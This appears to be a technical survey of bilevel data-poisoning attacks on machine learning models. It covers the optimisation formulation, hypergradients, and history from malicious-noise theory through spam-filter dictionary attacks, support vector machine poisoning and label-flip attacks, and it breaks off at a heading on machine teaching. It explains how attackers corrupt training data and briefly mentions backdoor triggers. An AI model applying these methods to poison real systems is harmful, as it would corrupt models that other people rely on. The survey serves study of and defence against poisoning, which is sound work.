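# Bilevel poisoning attacks on machine learning models: the formulation and its history, from support vector machines to graphs

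## What a poisoning attack is and why it has two levels

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the model fits a collection of examples. Anyone who can add or alter examples can therefore change the parameters without touching the model directly. For instance, fake ratings can push a product up a recommender system's list, and wrongly labelled messages can make a spam filter less accurate.

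The effect of a poison appears only after training, so to choose a good one, the attacker has to work out which model the learner would end up with for each candidate poison and then compare those models. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the solution of one optimisation problem appears as a constraint in another. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of data, and the inner problem is the learner's ordinary training on the altered data. Researchers have used this formulation against support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin), neural networks, and graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The 2019 graph attack Metattack uses this formulation.

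*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning in general as a bilevel problem and treats methods that avoid that problem as heuristics for it. This is fair as a definition, but it leaves open how much an attacker gains by solving the inner problem, and the heuristics sometimes do well.

### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's aim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, until the model misclassifies it. Poisoning happens during training and corrupts the model's parameters, so the model can later make errors even on ordinary inputs. NIST treats direct tampering with the parameters as a separate attack, called model poisoning.

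Evasion and poisoning are also different optimisation problems. With the model's parameters $w$ fixed, an evader maximises $\ell(y, x', w)$, the loss on an altered input $x'$ with true label $y$, over all $x'$ close enough to the original. In poisoning, every change to the training data also changes the trained parameters. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give this dependence as the reason poisoning attacks are harder to derive.

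A poisoner may need no more access than an ordinary user has. PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware, let users confirm or dispute its results. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a malicious user could gradually poison the system by submitting wrong corrections.

Attackers use this access for different goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes the prediction on chosen inputs and tries to leave other predictions unchanged. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier of street signs. An indiscriminate attack tilts the boundary between stop signs and speed limits so that stop signs in general are misclassified. A targeted attack makes the classifier read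 one particular stop sign as a speed limit while still classifying most others correctly. Backdoor attacks are a hybrid that requires access both during and after training. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in some training examples and later shows the model an input with the same pattern.

Terms for poisoning attacks vary between papers. NIST files indiscriminate poisoning under "availability" and targeted poisoning under "integrity". Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguish attacks by whether the attacker cares which wrong answer the model gives. In one of their experiments, the attacker wants handwritten 8s to be classified as 3s and doesn't care about the other digits. Some authors use "targeted" to mean that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, so readers need to check how each paper uses the word.

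### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its training settings, a gray-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker knows almost none of it. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because it gives a worst case. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the results as upper bounds on the damage, which is true only in the sense that extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker. If the attacker's optimiser fails to find the best poison, the measured damage is a lower bound on what a better optimiser could achieve with the same knowledge.

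An attacker who lacks the victim's data or model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and optimise the poison against it. The attacker may train the surrogate on similar data from elsewhere, use a different kind of learner, or do both. A surrogate also helps an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but cannot compute gradients through it, as with decision trees. The poison then has to transfer, which means it has to work on a model other than the one it was made for.

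Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the loss that the victim's model suffers on clean validation data once the poison is in its training set. Their analysis approximates that loss by a straight line. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the poison, the direction in which moving the poison hurts the victim fastest, and let $\hat g$ be the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who may move the poison by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it along $\hat g$, and the victim's loss rises by about

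$$\varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. So transfer depends on how sensitive the victim is, whatever the surrogate, and on how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the victim's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If it changes a great deal from one training sample to the next, the attacker is likely to settle on a peak that does not exist for the victim. For this reason simpler surrogates often serve better than complex ones. The straight-line approximation is safest for small moves or gently curved losses, and a poison that travels a long way from its starting point may break it.

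The attacker's budget limits the changes they can make. It is often a number of extra points, equal to a small fraction of the training set. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that alter only labels, attacks that alter only inputs, and attacks that alter both or invent whole examples. Where people check the labels, an attacker may have to make "clean-label" poisons, whose inputs change so slightly that the original label still looks right. Some clean-label attacks make tiny changes to a large share of the training examples. Cinà and colleagues consider such wide access a very demanding assumption, since few attackers could reach so much of the data. A budget can also cap the total change, as in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), which uses poisoning as a test case for a new solver. The attacker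 there changes only the numerical responses of real data points.

### The general problem

With these pieces the attacker's problem fits on one line:

$$\max_{D' \in \Phi} \; A(D', w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \, \mathcal{L}(D \cup D', w).$$

$D$ is the clean training data, $D'$ is the poison, and $\Phi$ is the set of poisons that the budget permits. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the pooled data $D \cup D'$ and the parameters $w$. "arg min" is the set of parameters that minimize this loss, and $w^*$ is the member of that set that training produces. $A$ is the attacker's objective, which scores how well the trained model serves the attacker. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, $D$ holds the untouched examples and $D'$ the altered ones.

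The choice of $A$ determines the type of attack. For an indiscriminate attack, $A$ is usually the trained model's loss on a clean validation set, which the attacker tries to maximise. For a targeted attack, $A$ can be minus the loss on the chosen inputs, computed with the wrong labels the attacker wants, so that a high score means the model has learned to make those mistakes. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can add a term that rewards accuracy on other inputs. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) covers all these cases by evaluating an arbitrary $A$ on an arbitrary set of target points. It also lets the learner retune its hyperparameters (training settings such as regularisation strength) in response to the poison. Most formulations hold these settings fixed, which a real learner might not do.

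The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the same structure in 1934, for markets in which one firm commits to an output and a rival then responds. The first firm, the leader, does best by working out the follower's response in advance. In poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower. The learner responds by training, which requires no awareness of the game.

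*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes a prediction game in which the learner commits to a model first and a data provider then modifies the inputs in response, much as spammers reword their messages once a filter is in place. The learner therefore has to anticipate the data provider's response. A poisoning attack also has two levels, but the attacker moves first and anticipates the learner, so a solution to one game is not a solution to the other.

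*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) classes the poisoning game as non-zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is not necessarily the other's gain. The learner evaluates the model's parameters on the training data, including the poison, while the attacker evaluates them on clean data.

### A learner with one parameter

A very small case shows all the parts. The learner has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and fits a single number $w$ to them by least squares. The attacker may add one more number $p$, anywhere between 0 and 10. Training minimises

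$$\mathcal{L}(p, w) = (w-1)^2 + (w-2)^2 + (w-3)^2 + (w-p)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $2(4w - 6 - p)$. Setting it to zero gives $w^* = (6+p)/4$, the average of the four numbers. The learner would have found 2 without the poison, so we have the attacker maximise the squared displacement $A = (w^* - 2)^2$.

Substituting the learner's response into the attacker's objective turns the two levels into one: $A = (p-2)^2/16$. Over the permitted range, $A$ is largest at $p = 10$, where $w^* = 4$ and $A = 4$. The damage depends heavily on the attacker's budget. If $p$ had no upper limit, the damage would be unbounded. If the learner had 300 clean numbers with the same average instead of three, the poison $p = 10$ would move the fit only from 2 to about 2.03.

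Substitution worked because the trained parameter has an explicit formula. For most learners it has none, and the attacker climbs by gradients instead. The gradient in question is the hypergradient, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poison, including the poison's effect on the trained model. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dA}{dD'} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial D'} + \left(\frac{dw^*}{dD'}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial A}{\partial w}.$$

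The first term on the right is the direct effect of the poison on the objective when the model's parameters are held fixed. The second is the indirect effect through the trained model, which is how much each parameter changes with the poison multiplied by how much the objective changes with that parameter, summed over the parameters. In many attacks the direct term is zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues note an exception for the support vector machine with a kernel (a measure of similarity between examples), where a poison point can become part of the trained model's formula.

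The hard part is computing the response $dw^*/dD'$, and there are two standard ways to do it. Implicit differentiation computes it from the conditions that hold at the optimum of training, regardless of the steps training took to get there. Unrolling differentiates through the training steps one by one.

In the example the direct term is zero, because $p$ does not occur in $(w-2)^2$. An attacker who held the model still would conclude that no poison has any effect. Implicit differentiation starts from the condition $2(4w - 6 - p) = 0$. The derivative of its left side is 8 with respect to $w$ and $-2$ with respect to $p$, so

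$$\frac{dw^*}{dp} = -\frac{-2}{8} = \frac{1}{4},$$

in agreement with the explicit formula. The hypergradient is then $\tfrac14 \cdot 2(w^*-2) = (p-2)/8$. Unrolling arrives at the same response gradually. If the learner runs gradient descent with a step size of 1/16 from a fixed starting value, the derivative of $w$ with respect to $p$ is 1/8 after one step, 3/16 after two and 7/32 after three, closing in on 1/4. An attacker who stops early gets the right direction here but too small a size.

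If the attacker's objective were the training loss itself, the second term of the chain rule would vanish, because $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w = 0$ wherever training has converged. The attacker needs to account for the learner's response because the two have different objectives.

### Why convex training does not make the attack easy

Least squares is among the easiest models to train because its loss is convex, with a single lowest point. The attacker can still get stuck at a poor solution, because the attacker's objective, $(p-2)^2/16$, is also convex and the attacker wants to maximize it. Gradient ascent from $p = 1$ moves to $p = 0$ and stops there with $A = 0.25$, a sixteenth of the value at $p = 10$. With one poison value, the attacker can simply try both ends of the range. With $n$ poison values, each with its own lower and upper limit, a convex objective reaches its maximum at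 one of the $2^n$ corners of the allowed region.

*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that the inner problem is easy on its own, because finding the follower's best response to one fixed decision is an ordinary linear programme. The whole problem is hard because the follower has exponentially many candidate responses (the "bases" of the linear programme), and there is no efficient way to decide whether any of them meets the conditions of the whole problem. Settling for a local optimum does not help in general, since even recognising one can be NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) finds that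 when the leader controls a single variable, a local optimum can be computed in polynomial time, though checking that a point is the global optimum is still hard.

Nonlinear bilevel problems can be harder still. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove that bilevel problems built from polynomials sit one level above NP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. They also show that the outer objective can have jumps even when the functions at both levels are smooth. These worst-case results do not show that poisoning a particular regression is hard, but they mean that an attacker using gradient ascent has no general guarantee of finding the strongest poison.

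### When training has several minima

So far $w^*$ has been a single point. Suppose instead that the learner in the example minimises the sum of absolute distances, $|w-1| + |w-2| + |w-3| + |w-p|$. This loss is still convex. With $p = 10$, however, every $w$ from 2 to 3 attains the same lowest value, and the attacker's score $(w-2)^2$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The question "how good is this poison?" no longer has one answer. (The example also shows imperfect transfer: the poison that drags a least-squares surrogate to 4 gets this victim no further than 3.)

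The classical literature offers two conventions for ties. The optimistic one assumes that the follower breaks them in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic one assumes the opposite. Here the attacker gains 1 under the optimistic convention but nothing under the pessimistic one, because $w = 2$ is among the minima for every permitted $p$. The implicit formula also fails, because it divides by the second derivative of the loss, which is zero between 2 and 3, where the loss is flat.

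This problem is severe for neural networks, because when a network has more parameters than training examples, there are typically infinitely many settings that fit the data equally well. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that the matrix of second derivatives, which implicit differentiation has to invert, is then singular, so many different responses $dw^*/dD'$ satisfy the same equation. The paper also argues that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention describes what algorithms find in practice, which depends on the procedure. A "cold start" retrains from the same initial parameters after every change to the outer variables, while a "warm start" saves time by continuing from the previous parameters. Vicol and colleagues found that warm-started inner solutions can store a surprising amount of information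 about the outer objective. A poison tuned with warm starts may therefore owe part of its apparent success to the history of the attacker's own simulation, which a victim who trains from scratch will not share.

Muñoz-González and colleagues note that even convex training may lack a unique solution, so they score each poison at whichever solution their own training run finds. A more principled approach is to consider the function a network computes instead of its parameters, because many parameter settings can compute the same function. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* for problems with squared losses at both levels, where the best function is unique even though the best parameters are not. They write that strong guarantees remain scarce for nonconvex inner problems in general, and that a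 small change to the inner problem can still greatly change the hypergradient.

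## From malicious noise to the first optimised poison, 1993 to 2012

Before anyone computed gradients through training, theorists asked how much bad data a learner could tolerate. Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning in 1984 and extended it to include errors in the data a year later. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) then derived limits on the error rate at which learning is still possible.

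In Valiant's model, a learner requests labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution. Whatever the distribution, the learner must, with high probability, return a rule whose error rate on it is below a chosen $\varepsilon$. In the malicious version, an adversary answers each request with probability $\beta$ and can supply any example. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state.

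Kearns and Li prove that learning is impossible, for all but trivial classes of rules, once $\beta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A learner with a target accuracy of 90% ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) can therefore tolerate at most about 9% bad examples. The proof uses two rules that disagree about two inputs, $u$ and $v$. Rule 1 makes $u$ positive and $v$ negative, and rule 2 does the opposite. If rule 1 is correct, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the honest positive examples are $u$, and the adversary always supplies $v$ as a positive example. Among the positive examples, $u$ then appears with frequency $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and $v$ with frequency $\beta$. If rule 2 is correct, these frequencies are swapped. The positive examples therefore have the same distribution under both rules when $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The same argument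 applies to the negative examples, so the learner can only guess which rule is correct, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$.

This adversary only has to fake evidence for the rival rule, so it doesn't need to optimise anything. But the proof also relies on a distribution chosen to suit the adversary, so a particular learner on a particular data set won't necessarily collapse at 9%. Kearns and Li also show that, for finite classes of rules, a learner can tolerate any $\beta$ below $\varepsilon/4$ by choosing the rule that disagrees least with a large enough sample, though finding that rule may take very long. The learner also needs a lot of data when $\beta$ is close to the information-theoretic limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that it needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ is the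 gap between $\beta$ and the limit and $d$ measures how rich the class of rules is.

Random label noise is far milder. For some classes, efficient algorithms can learn despite random flips at any rate below one half. Theorists still use this contrast between "benign" and "adversarial" noise, as in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

### Dragging an anomaly detector off centre

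In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) moved from studying errors to studying attackers with a purpose. They call an attack causative if it alters training and exploratory if it only probes the finished model. Either kind can be targeted or indiscriminate. It can violate integrity, by letting intrusions through, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes unusable. These distinctions are independent, so an availability attack can be targeted, for instance by making a service useless for one person. NIST later paired availability with indiscriminate poisoning, which leaves no obvious place for that case.

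Barreno and colleagues also analyse one causative attack exactly. The victim is a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and flags everything outside. It retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point $G$ that lies outside the sphere, so it keeps adding points at the sphere's edge, on the line from the centre to $G$. Each one pulls the mean towards $G$, but the mean gets harder to move as the data accumulates. If the detector starts with $N$ clean points, moving the mean by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ attack points. That is about $1.7N$ for one radius and $19N$ for three.

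Kloft and Laskov (2010) noted in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that this reassuring result depends on the detector never discarding old data. Detectors usually have to discard it because normal traffic changes. Suppose the detector keeps a window of $n$ points and makes room for each new point by removing one copy of the current mean. Then $i$ attack points shift the centre by $i/n$ radii, so an attacker needs only $3n$ points to move it three radii.

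Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new arrival. Against this detector, the attacker must solve an optimisation problem to place each new point. For each stored point, the attacker finds the position that would replace it and pull the centre furthest, then uses the best of these positions. In simulations the centre again moved at a steady rate, faster in higher dimensions. The attack is greedy, so an attacker who planned several points ahead might do better.

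The picture changes if the attacker controls only a fraction $\nu$ of the incoming points. With the detector that removes the current mean, each arrival changes the expected displacement $D$ by

$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n},$$

because attack points push the centre outwards while honest ones pull it back. The displacement levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$ however long the attack lasts. Reaching a displacement of $D$ therefore takes a share of more than $D/(1+D)$, which has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit. In both cases the attacker's share of the data has to balance a contribution from the honest share.

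On real web traffic, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to control 15.2% of the traffic to hide one particular exploit. In a simulation, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across 20 exploits, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%, which could be a serious obstacle for an attacker at a busy site. The guarantee assumes that the centre of honest traffic stays where it began, but detectors are designed to forget old data because traffic drifts. A longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, adds a bound involving the detector's false positive rate.

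### A dictionary against a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns to give a word a high score if it appears in a larger share of spam than of legitimate mail, and it scores each message using the scores of its most informative words. The attacker can send messages but cannot choose their labels. He fills the messages with words from legitimate mail, and the victim's system correctly labels them as spam. After retraining, those words count as evidence of spam.

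Nelson and colleagues write the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem. Let $\mathbf a$ be the set of words in the attack message, $\mathbf m$ the next legitimate message, and $I_{\mathbf a}(\mathbf m)$ the spam score of $\mathbf m$ after the filter has trained on $\mathbf a$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\mathbf a} \; \mathbb E_{\mathbf m \sim \mathbf p}\,[\,I_{\mathbf a}(\mathbf m)\,],$$

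where $\mathbf p$ expresses what the attacker knows about the victim's mail. This is already the two-level problem, since $I_{\mathbf a}$ depends on the retrained filter. It has an easy answer, because adding a word to the attack leaves the scores of other words alone, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. So the attacker should include every word the victim might receive. In practice an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail sends a whole dictionary, and one who knows the message to be blocked sends only the words in it.

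With 10,000 training messages, about 100 attack messages made of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet postings caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were only about 1% of the training data by count, but they were very long. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. In the narrower attack, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a particular message changed its classification in 60% of cases, though this test used 300 attack messages and only 20 target messages.

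Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if accuracy drops. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not detect the narrower attack, because that attack targets a future message that the defender has no copy of.

### Games in which the learner moves first

Other researchers meanwhile treated adversarial learning as a game about future inputs. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) had the learner and the adversary choose simultaneously, and found conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Because spammers can often probe a filter before they write their messages, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the learner commit first in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial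 Prediction Problems*. The learner minimises its loss on the assumption that the adversary will choose, from its best replies, the one that is worst for the learner. This assumption is called the pessimistic convention.

They write the game as a bilevel problem and solve a special case in which the adversary has a smooth convex loss, may move inputs anywhere in feature space, and incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance an input moves. The adversary's best reply is then to move each input along the model's weight vector, by an amount that a single equation determines. Replacing the inner problem with one such equation per example lets a standard solver look for a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at an optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem. This point may be only a local optimum.

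Brückner and Scheffer mention the opposite order, in which the data generator moves first, but find that it doesn't fit the idea of an adversary, who would have to announce how future data will change. The objection is sound for test data, but a poisoner doesn't have to announce anything.

### How a support vector machine works

The attacks so far targeted learners that compute a mean or a table of counts, whose response to new data is easy to write as a formula. A support vector machine has no such formula, but its solution has enough structure that an attacker can calculate how it changes with the training data.

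The machine separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The lines $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = -1$ mark the edges of the margin, and a smaller $w$ puts them further apart. The second term, called the hinge loss, penalises every training point that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The constant $C$ sets how heavily this loss counts relative to the width of the margin.

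At the optimum, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. Each training point has a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and its position constrains that weight. Reserve points lie beyond the margin on their correct side and have $\alpha_i = 0$, so deleting one would leave the model unchanged. Error points lie inside the margin or across the boundary and have $\alpha_i = C$. Some of them are correctly classified but too close to the boundary. Margin points lie exactly on the margin's edge and have weights between 0 and $C$.

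The inputs enter $f$ only through dot products. Replacing each dot product with a kernel $K(x_i, x_j)$ gives curved boundaries, and the rest of the theory stays the same.

### Moving one poison uphill

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who knows the training data and adds one point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$. The attacker wants to place $x_c$ so as to maximise the hinge loss on a separate validation set. Write $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ for the amount by which a point clears the margin. The attacker's objective is then

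$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max(0, -g_k),$$

with the sum over validation points. To follow its gradient, the attacker has to know how the trained machine responds as $x_c$ moves.

Let $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, so that $g_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1$. Move one coordinate of the poison slightly and mark derivatives with a prime. Reserve points keep weight 0 and error points keep weight $C$, as long as no point changes sets. Suppose that the poison is itself an error point, so that $\alpha_c = C$. Then only the margin points' weights $\alpha_s$ and the offset $b$ can adjust. They have to adjust so that the margin points stay on the margin and the weights of the two classes stay in balance, as the KKT conditions require:

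$$Q_{ss}\,\alpha_s' + y_s b' + Q_{sc}'\,\alpha_c = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \alpha_s' = 0.$$

These are linear equations, one for each margin point and one for the balance, and solving them gives $\alpha_s'$ and $b'$. This is implicit differentiation, with a matrix in place of the single second derivative in the one-parameter example. The gradient of the attacker's objective follows:

$$L' = -\sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} \bigl( Q_{ks}\,\alpha_s' + y_k b' + Q_{kc}'\,\alpha_c \bigr).$$

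The terms in $\alpha_s'$ and $b'$ come from changes in the rest of the machine, and the last term comes from the poison's direct appearance in the formula for $f$. Every term is proportional to $\alpha_c$, so if the poison ever becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ is zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

The poison enters the gradient only through the derivatives of the kernel, so the method works with any differentiable kernel and yields an actual input. Some earlier attacks on kernel methods had found good positions only in the kernel's implicit feature space, which are of little use to an attacker who must supply a real image or message. Mei and Zhu later used the optimality conditions to build a framework for many learners, and others used them for exact certificates, which are proofs that no poison within a given budget can change a prediction.

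The algorithm starts by copying a point from the class under attack and flipping its label. It retrains the SVM with this point included, computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the point a small fixed distance along the gradient, and repeats until the loss stops rising. An incremental method updates the previous solution instead of retraining from scratch. With a linear kernel, the loss can grow without limit as the point moves away, so the attacker must also bound its position. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, confine the point to a box and move it back to the edge whenever a step takes it outside.

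The steps have to be small because the gradient is valid only while the margin, error and reserve sets keep the same members. A linear SVM with $C = 1$ and four training points illustrates this. Two positive points are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, a negative point is at $(-1,0)$, and the poison, labelled negative, is at $(0,p)$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the solution is $w = (1, -p)$ and $b = 0$, so the boundary tilts further as $p$ increases. A positive validation point at $(1,2)$ has hinge loss $2p$, so the gradient is constant at 2.

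At $p = 1$ the poison reaches the margin and stops being an error point. Beyond that, the solution is $w = (1, -1/p)$ and the loss is $2/p$, so moving the poison further reduces the damage. An attacker at $p = 0.9 $ who followed the gradient for a step of length 2 would cut the loss from 1.8 to about 0.7. Biggio and colleagues have no efficient way to find the longest safe step, and an ordinary line search would have to retrain the machine for each large trial step, so they settle for many tiny steps.

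### What one poison did to digit recognition

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial two-dimensional data, where they could also compute the loss for every possible position of the poison point. With a linear kernel, the attack moved the point to a corner of the box it was confined to. With a nonlinear kernel, the attack reached a good local maximum of the loss, which was also where the point caused the most classification error in the region they examined.

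They then tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, in three tasks: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each support vector machine had a linear kernel and trained on 100 images, with 500 more for validation and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack begins by flipping an image's label, and the starting error already includes the effect of that flip, so nearly all of the increase came from altering the image's pixels. As the pixels changed, the foot of the 7 straightened until the digit looked more like a 1, and the 4 gained a rounded outline like that of a 0.

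These effects are large for one image, but the training set had only about a hundred images, and the runs were examples chosen for display. Biggio and colleagues also added more poisons and averaged the results over repeated random samples. The error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied a good deal between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. They optimised these poisons one at a time, so optimising them jointly might have done more harm.

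The attacker must also control the label. Nelson's spammer could not have used the attack in this form, since a message with the wrong label has to get past whoever does the labelling. The optimiser also outputs a list of numbers. For a digit, those numbers are the image itself, but for an email, the attacker still has to find a message that produces them.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker change only labels. The inputs stay as they are, and the attacker picks which labels $y_i$ to reverse, subject to a total cost. Let $S$ be the clean training set, $S'$ the same set with the altered labels $y_i'$, and $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ the classifiers that result from them. With a loss $V$ and a test set $T$, the problem is

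$$\max_{y'} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} V(y, f_{S'}(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{S'} \in \arg\min_f \; \gamma \sum_i V(y_i', f(x_i)) + \lVert f \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ weighs the fit to the data against the simplicity of the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this a bilevel optimisation problem and judge it intractable as it stands. Labels are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow, and picking 20 labels out of 300 allows more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. They tried exhaustive search anyway and gave up after a month.

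Their way out is to change the attacker's objective. The attacker now looks for labels that the clean classifier $f_S$ fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well:

$$\min_{y'} \Bigl\{ \min_f \Bigl[ \gamma \sum_i V(y_i', f(x_i)) + \lVert f \rVert^2 \Bigr] - \gamma \sum_i V(y_i', f_S(x_i)) \Bigr\}.$$

The inner minimum is what the learner computes when it trains on the altered labels. The outer problem is now also a minimisation, so the two merge into a single minimisation over labels and classifier together. They could not merge in the original problem because the attacker was maximising while the learner was minimising. However, the new objective no longer includes the test set. A classifier that fits labels on which the clean classifier has high loss will probably do badly on clean data, but this is not guaranteed.

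To solve the merged problem, Xiao and colleagues list every training point twice, once with each label, and give the two copies weights that add up to 1. They let the weights be fractional, then alternate between training an ordinary support vector machine with the weights fixed and solving a linear programme for the best weights with the classifier fixed. Each step lowers the objective, and the process usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, or about 3 seconds for 300 points. The attacker then flips the labels of the points whose flipped copies have the largest weights, until the budget runs out. The alternation can settle on a poor local solution, and rounding the weights can weaken the attack further.

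The algorithm starts with the retrained classifier's losses set to zero, so in the first round it flips the points that the clean classifier gets right by the widest distance. One of the baselines in the experiments does nearly the same thing, flipping the points furthest from the boundary without considering how the learner will react. The difference between the two methods' results therefore gives a rough idea of how much anticipating the learner's reaction improves the attack.

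Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels each method had to flip before the error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing, on ten data sets with 200 training points each. With a curved (radial basis function) kernel, their method did much better than the baseline. It needed fewer flips on all ten data sets, for example 17% of the labels against 32% on a set of DNA sequences. With a linear kernel the advantage mostly disappeared, and the method needed fewer flips on five data sets, more on four, and the same number on one. Xiao and colleagues write that their method flips fewer labels with either kernel, but their linear results don't support this.

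Random flips were much weaker against the curved kernel. On two artificial data sets, flipping 20 of 100 labels at random hardly changed the error of support vector machines with this kernel, while flipping 20 chosen labels raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Chosen flips also greatly increased the error of a support vector machine variant built to withstand random label noise.

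## One formulation for many learners, from 2013

Up to 2012, each attack needed its own mathematics, depending on whether the learner was a mean, a table of word counts or a support vector machine. A common formulation came from research on machine teaching, the problem of designing a training set that leads a learner to a model the teacher has already chosen. Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a first paper on this problem, the inverse of machine learning, in 2013.

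### The attacker as a teacher

In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) explains the idea with a student who has to learn the threshold on a line between negative and positive examples. If the student waits for random examples, he needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to get within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. If he can choose which points to ask about, he can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one on each side of it and close together. Two points are also enough to teach a linear support vector machine any chosen boundary.

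Tina can use so few examples because she knows Steve's learning algorithm. She has to find the smallest training set for which that algorithm returns the target model, which is a bilevel problem. Steve can also be a person, if Tina has a good enough model of how people learn. In one experiment, people who studied an optimised training set classified 72.5% of test items correctly, compared with 69.8% for people who studied randomly drawn examples.

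A poisoner who wants the victim to learn a particular model has the same problem as Tina, but the victim already has data and may notice large changes to it.

### Risk, effort and the learner's optimality conditions

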